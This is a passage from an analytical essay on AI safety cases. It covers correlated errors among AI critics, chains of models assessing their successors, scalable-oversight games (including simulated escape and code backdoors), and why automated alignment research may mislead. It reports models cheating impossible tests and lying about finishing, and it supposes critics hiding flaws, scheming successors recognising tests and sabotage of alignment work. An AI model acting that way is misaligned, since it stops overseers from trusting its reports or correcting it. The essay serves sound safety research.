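|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 3–8 |
| Different small models, numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| One small model asked repeatedly, numerical estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The last row is closest to the panel. The 40 roles might make the answers more varied, but answers from one model can still rest on the same mistaken beliefs. Showing the copies one another's answers probably raises r. The panel most likely provides little more than one independent opinion.

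Its own results also suggest this. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 50 independent ones should vary by only about 1.4 points between runs. The observed spread of 4 to 7 points is what averaging two to six independent answers would give. The copies may have followed one another within each run, or the weighting may have let a few copies that rarely changed their answers dominate. This calculation leaves out errors that are the same in every run.

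Barrett and colleagues also tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and found it better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated just by being cautious. Someone who knows only that 35% of such questions end in "yes" can answer 35% every time and be perfectly calibrated. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters.

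Safety cases need extreme probabilities. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven parts requires 99.3% confidence in each part. A cautious panel whose answers vary by several points between runs can't support a figure like that. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts, perhaps assisted by models, to estimate these probabilities for now, and consider the numbers most useful for comparing versions of an argument. A current model would probably forecast much better than GPT-4o-mini, but 50 copies of it would still share its errors.

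The disagreements within the panel may be more useful than its averages. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the members disagreed widely about whether M's tests resemble real use, the company could send a human expert to check that claim first.

### Different developers

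An obvious remedy is to use a critic from another developer. Mixing models does reduce shared errors in some tests, as the fall in r from 0.91 to 0.59 suggests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to how independent the failures were, which is another reason to doubt the 40 roles. Mixing models helped more than the other changes did, but majority voting gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and no combination beat the best single model.

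Choosing a checker from a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that a checker from another model family would share fewer errors with the existing judge, and found that it didn't. Errors from Google's Gemma and a large Qwen model were more alike than errors from the two Qwen models. Replacing the judge helped most when the replacement made different mistakes, with a gain of 10.0 points for the replacement with the least similar errors and 3.0 for the one with the most similar. The study compared only six arrangements, so this pattern needs checking elsewhere.

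*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation between the model that builds something and the model that checks it, and measuring it again whenever either model changes. It also points out that every kind of checker judges the work against a specification it can't question. If the company's instructions define sabotage too narrowly, critics from five developers will all apply the same narrow definition.

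A company that uses several critics should collect every objection instead of letting the majority vote some down. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Nobody can tell which model is right on a given quiz question without the answer key, but in a safety review a person can often check a lone objection by looking at the log. The drawback is that the company will also collect every critic's false alarms.

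### Different information

Two critics that read the same incomplete report will probably miss the same omission, even if different developers trained them. The company could therefore give one critic the report and another the raw logs.

This remedy is promising but less well tested than using a model from another developer. The fact-checking study did not test it, because all the models received the same evidence. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, the tool that fetched the cited papers caught the most citation errors, but it differed from the other systems in other ways too, and the comparison did not measure whether the systems' errors were correlated. A cleaner experiment would give the same model two different sets of documents and count the flaws it missed with both.

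### Test items that people have verified

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and subject model against answers known to be right, but they did not test how well this works. Calibration shows a company how much to trust the checkers' agreement, but it doesn't make the checkers more independent.

For the case about M, people could plant 100 flaws, confirm that each is real, and record which ones each critic misses. Suppose each critic misses 20, including 12 that both miss. The 95% confidence interval for the share that both miss runs from about 7% to 20%, which excludes the 4% expected from independent critics. With only 25 flaws and three missed by both, the interval would run from roughly 3% to 31%, and the company couldn't tell whether the critics' errors were independent.

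The planted flaws should include some that the company considers likely blind spots, such as test tasks that look like tests, because critics may share few mistakes on arithmetic but many on questions such as whether a task looks like a test. The planted flaws also have to look like real ones, or a critic that protects M could tell which flaws were planted and pass the test by reporting all 100.

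## Using each model to assess its successor

Suppose the company accepts the safety case for M and then has M help write the case for its more capable successor, M2. M designs tests, runs them, looks for flaws and drafts the argument. If people accept that case too, M2 does the same for M3, and so on. The plan's appeal is that people might be unable to assess M10 by themselves, but M9 would be nearly as capable as M10 and could explain what it found.

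Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research* describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies. The closest thing to a real step toward this so far may be an experiment in which Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. The two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. But raising a model's score on an audit is easier than deciding whether the model is safe.

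### A circle or a chain

The plan is circular if all the evidence for trusting M comes from M itself, from related models, or from later models that M helped to approve. For example, the company might have M2 recheck M's 10,000 test tasks and cite the result as evidence for M, even though the company's only reason to trust M2 is a safety case that M wrote. GSN's ban on loops wouldn't prevent this, because the loop runs through two documents. Adding M3 and M4 wouldn't help, because there would be no independent evidence for trusting them either.

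The plan is only a chain if people have good evidence about M that doesn't depend on any of these models, and each model then assesses the next. Errors still accumulate. Suppose that in each generation there is a 3% chance that the company accepts an unsafe model and nobody notices. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in ten generations is

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%.

The 3% error rate is only an illustration, and holding it constant is optimistic if later models are harder to assess. If the rate rose by one percentage point per generation, from 3% to 12%, the chance of at least one mistake in ten assessments would be 54%. If it stayed at 3% but an outside check caught half of the mistakes, the chance of at least one uncaught mistake would be 14%. If all ten assessments relied on the same test and had no other source of error, the chance of a mistake would stay at 3%, but that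 mistake would affect all ten models.

If the models assess one another in a circle, the company can't do this calculation, because its only estimate of the error rate would come from the models whose reliability is in doubt.

The evidence about M needs the most care, because if people wrongly conclude that M is trustworthy, an untrustworthy model would help assess M2. Anthropic has warned that the first models to carry out important alignment projects on their own could, if misaligned, sabotage the work in ways that people fail to notice or undo.

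### Whether smaller steps help

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on such chains. They had models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They gave each model an Elo score, as in chess, for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400)).

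A chain works only if every step works, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each step. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best success rates they calculated were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

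Smaller steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Suppose that advantage is 400 points, the gap in ability is also 400, and scores in the game rise one for one with ability. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two smaller steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

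These figures don't predict how a real chain would perform. Engels and colleagues instructed the stronger models to beat the overseer, which M2 might not try to do. They also tested only single steps, and they warn that errors in a real chain may depend on one another.

### Misleading assessments without sabotage

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at AISI, argue that a chain can fail even if no model in it tries to deceive anyone. They assume that the first model is not scheming, meaning that it does not strategically pursue a hidden goal. Their concern is that researchers fail to align the next model but believe they have succeeded, so they set aside cases where researchers know they have failed.

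In each generation, people and models produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. It could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. To justify using the model, the assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred models with an estimated risk of 1% is scheming. If the next model will also do safety research, the assessment must cover whether people can evaluate that research well enough to assess the model after that.

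Some of this work has clear criteria, such as whether a program runs, while tasks that lack them are called "fuzzy". People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but make systematic errors of judgement on others. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many tasks where people make such errors. One is inferring from test results how a model will behave in real use, because nobody can safely check the answer by giving a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm. Another is combining evidence from many studies whose errors are related.

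Individual studies can therefore be wrong without anyone noticing. M might conclude from a poor honesty test that M2 is honest, and human reviewers might agree.

The overall assessment can also be wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any research, that M2 is scheming. M produces ten studies, each certain to be favourable if M2 is not scheming and 50% likely to be favourable if it is. All ten are favourable. If the studies are independent, the chance that M2 is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

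Now suppose that all ten studies assume M2 can't recognise a test. There is a 5% chance that this is false, in which case a scheming M2 would pass all ten. The probability of ten favourable results from a scheming model is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.051, and the chance that M2 is scheming is

(0.2 × 0.051) / (0.2 × 0.051 + 0.8) ≈ 1.3%.

That is about fifty times as high, and further studies with the same assumption could never bring it below 1.2%.

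Such connections are hard to estimate and can change suddenly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used data from a period of rising house prices to estimate how mortgage defaults were related. When prices fell, loans that had seemed largely unrelated defaulted together. The company could avoid combining so many studies by having M choose the few most important ones, but then it would have to trust that choice.

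People make all these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

- Optimisation pressure: training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that people miss.
- Alien mistakes: a model may go wrong in ways a human wouldn't. It might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the test to the model taking it.
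- More closely related research: copies of a model share weights, training and data, so their errors are more alike than those of different people.
- Volume: an assessment may rely on far more studies than before, which makes connections between them harder to find.
- Arguments beyond human understanding: aligning a superintelligence may require reasoning that nobody can follow.

Optimisation pressure can improve a model's work while lowering the share of its errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the work contains 50 errors that reviewers would notice and 50 that they would miss, and training removes 45 of the noticeable ones. The share that reviewers catch falls from 50% to 9%, although the number of hidden errors hasn't changed. Reviewers who see only five errors may wrongly conclude that the work is nearly perfect. The problem would be worse if training also taught the model to make its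 noticeable errors look convincing.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin, also at AISI, explains why alignment researchers may not be able to rely on later experiments to expose bad judgement, as scientists usually do. Researchers who want a more capable model can try an idea and see whether benchmark scores rise. They can't test whether a superintelligence is aligned by releasing it, because if it were misaligned, they couldn't correct the design after the catastrophe.

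### Why better training may not fix this

A company could train M on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill generalises to similar tasks that they can't. For example, it might train M to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that M can design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, M learns to predict the results of bad tests. The company also can't check whether the skill has generalised without some way to grade the harder task. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Clymer reports a similar objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and sums it up as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

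Debate and related methods instead divide a hard question into easier ones. According to Bowkis and colleagues, some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a different model is to M2. The answers will also be probabilities with correlated errors, which existing methods can't combine satisfactorily. Dividing the question can still help if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

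The steps of the argument have very different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Models mislead people about hard tasks | Data: on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples |
| People judge some research badly | History, such as physicists' belief in an ether that carried light; judgement about how far alignment research is similar |
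| Ignoring connections between studies causes overconfidence | Mathematics; the size of the effect in real assessments is unknown |
| AI errors are harder to spot than human ones | Mostly judgement, though experiments do show that different models share errors |
| Researchers can't learn safely from a wrong verdict | Judgement about how much harm one bad model could do |
| Generalisation and debate are not yet enough | Analysis of existing methods, without a new experiment |

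The figures in the first row come from tasks designed to be impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are easy to catch today. The argument establishes a serious way the plan could fail, but not how likely it is to do so.

### The case for going ahead

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely if they start with the parts they can check. People have a good record of evaluating work by experiment or mathematical proof. They are much worse at evaluating what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue.

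Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. Once AI can do this experimental work as well as the best human researchers, a company could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, on how training generalises and on what happens inside models. These experiments would improve the methods people use to evaluate conceptual work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other sciences.

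Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone must combine the results into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without major new theory for the first AI that matches top alignment researchers. If they needed a lot of AI help with the theory, it would have to come from another AI, "on pain of circularity".

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. In automated audits, Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much better than the Claude models of six months earlier, and GPT-5.2 behaved about as well as Opus 4.5. Fairly simple changes to training practically eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests. Leike thinks people need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to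 do it, so they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could still read and understand the model's work, and it could then help with the next model.

Leike concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what today's models produce. Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite considerable effort. Leike suggests making up for models' poor judgement by having them try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Replication would remove chance errors, but copies of M would probably repeat any mistake that M makes consistently.

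The evidence since then is mixed. Research agents have done well on failures that benchmarks can measure but badly on the open-ended questions Kirgis and colleagues set them.

Chen and colleagues respond to Bowkis and colleagues by limiting the task. They argue that their agents are safer to use because fixes are tested against benchmarks chosen in advance rather than assessed by flawed human judgement. That is a good reason to start with such tasks, but somebody still had to choose the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even experiments with apparently clear results involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript.

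Published replies to their paper also question whether people would be so easily misled. If people know that some AI research is bad but not which parts, they may discount all of it. A million AI-written papers might then persuade them no more than a few thousand human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort. This is plausible, but it requires people to discount the body of research as a whole, not just each study separately. In the example with M2, each favourable study doubled the odds that M2 was safe. If a cautious reader instead multiplied the odds by only 1.2 per study, ten studies would multiply them by about six, but a hundred would multiply them by about 80 million.

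Another reply comes from the testing of physical machines, where engineers measure which situations their tests have covered instead of relying on an overall impression. Doing the same for AI would leave fewer fuzzy judgements, but it wouldn't help if M2 behaves differently when tested.

### Automation collapse

Geoffrey Irving, one of the four AISI researchers, had earlier helped develop "automation collapse", an argument challenging the idea that experiments make automated work easy to check. Suppose M invents a new method for training M2, and the company accepts the method because M2 passes the company's tests. The company still needs an argument that the tests would have exposed a bad method. It has to explain why M2 couldn't game the tests, why M couldn't have tuned the method to them, and why the results carry over to real use.

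The company would need much the same argument if its own engineers had invented the method, so in terms of safety the automated plan "collapses" into a human-written one. People could avoid this by checking M's reasoning as well as the test results, but then they would have to judge new and perhaps very strange arguments.

None of this rules out automation, which might still be much faster, but the company should write the safety argument for its automated plan before it starts. Writing the argument may also show that the company needs less automation than it thought. If the argument depends only on M's ability to find situations in which M2 misbehaves, the company can use M for that and design the rest itself.

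### What would break the circle

The company needs some evidence about M that no model in the chain could have influenced and that would probably look different if M were unsafe. For example, an outside group could write and grade its own tests, or people could check a random sample of M's real work against logs that M can't edit. The company would need new evidence of this kind for M2, since M's good behaviour is weak evidence of how a more capable model will behave. It should also record which claims depend on M's assessments. If it later finds that M hid flaws, it will have to reassess those parts of the case for M2 and everything that relies on them.

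Outside evidence covers only the behaviours somebody thought to look for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the behaviour behind a safety incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Standard alignment tests don't measure most of the behaviours involved, which researchers had not considered especially worrying. The reproduction took a lot of work and succeeded only because the researchers knew what to look for. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict new failures from those seen in earlier generations of models, but they have not tested the idea.

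If a simple, trusted program can check a formal proof, it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote the proof is honest. A proof might establish that the test checker reads every file, or that a formal description of the sandbox includes no route to the internet. But it can't establish that M2 is honest, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty that captures what the company cares about.

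A proof also can't reveal a mistake in translating the claim into logic, like those in Bloomfield's test. For the benchmark in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), annotators compared mathematical texts with formal versions and marked 750 of the 4,982 links between them (15%) as unfaithful, but 296 of the 460 items (64%) were unfaithful overall. These error rates are probably not typical, since a benchmark needs plenty of faulty examples, but they show that a modest share of bad links can make most items unfaithful. For a safety case, someone would also have to confirm that the real sandbox matches its formal description.

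Before relying on M as a critic, the company can test whether it finds planted flaws. To show with 95% confidence that M misses no more than 3% of such flaws, the company would need M to find all of 99 planted flaws, since 0.97^99 is just under 5%. It would have to repeat the test with M2 before M2 assessed M3. Bowkis and colleagues suggest harder tests for the models and the people who supervise them. Non-experts could supervise AI on tasks that experts can grade, models could work on research problems whose solutions appeared after their training, and a model could hide errors in a collection of papers for others to find.

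All such tests use flaws that somebody already understands, so they can't measure how often M would miss a kind of flaw that first appears in M2. They also can't measure how M would behave if it recognised the test.

People therefore still have to answer the questions that tests and proofs can't settle. In the case for M2, these include whether the tests resemble real use, which studies share an assumption and how much risk to accept. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses deferring to AIs on some tasks while people keep control of others, which would leave people more time for these questions. But Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail on fuzzy questions of this sort.

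Human control can also become a formality. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares this to a child king with a trusted grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but predicting what the kingdom will do requires understanding the vizier. The company could test for this by occasionally giving its decision-makers a favourable recommendation from M on a case with a serious planted flaw, and counting how often they reject the recommendation.
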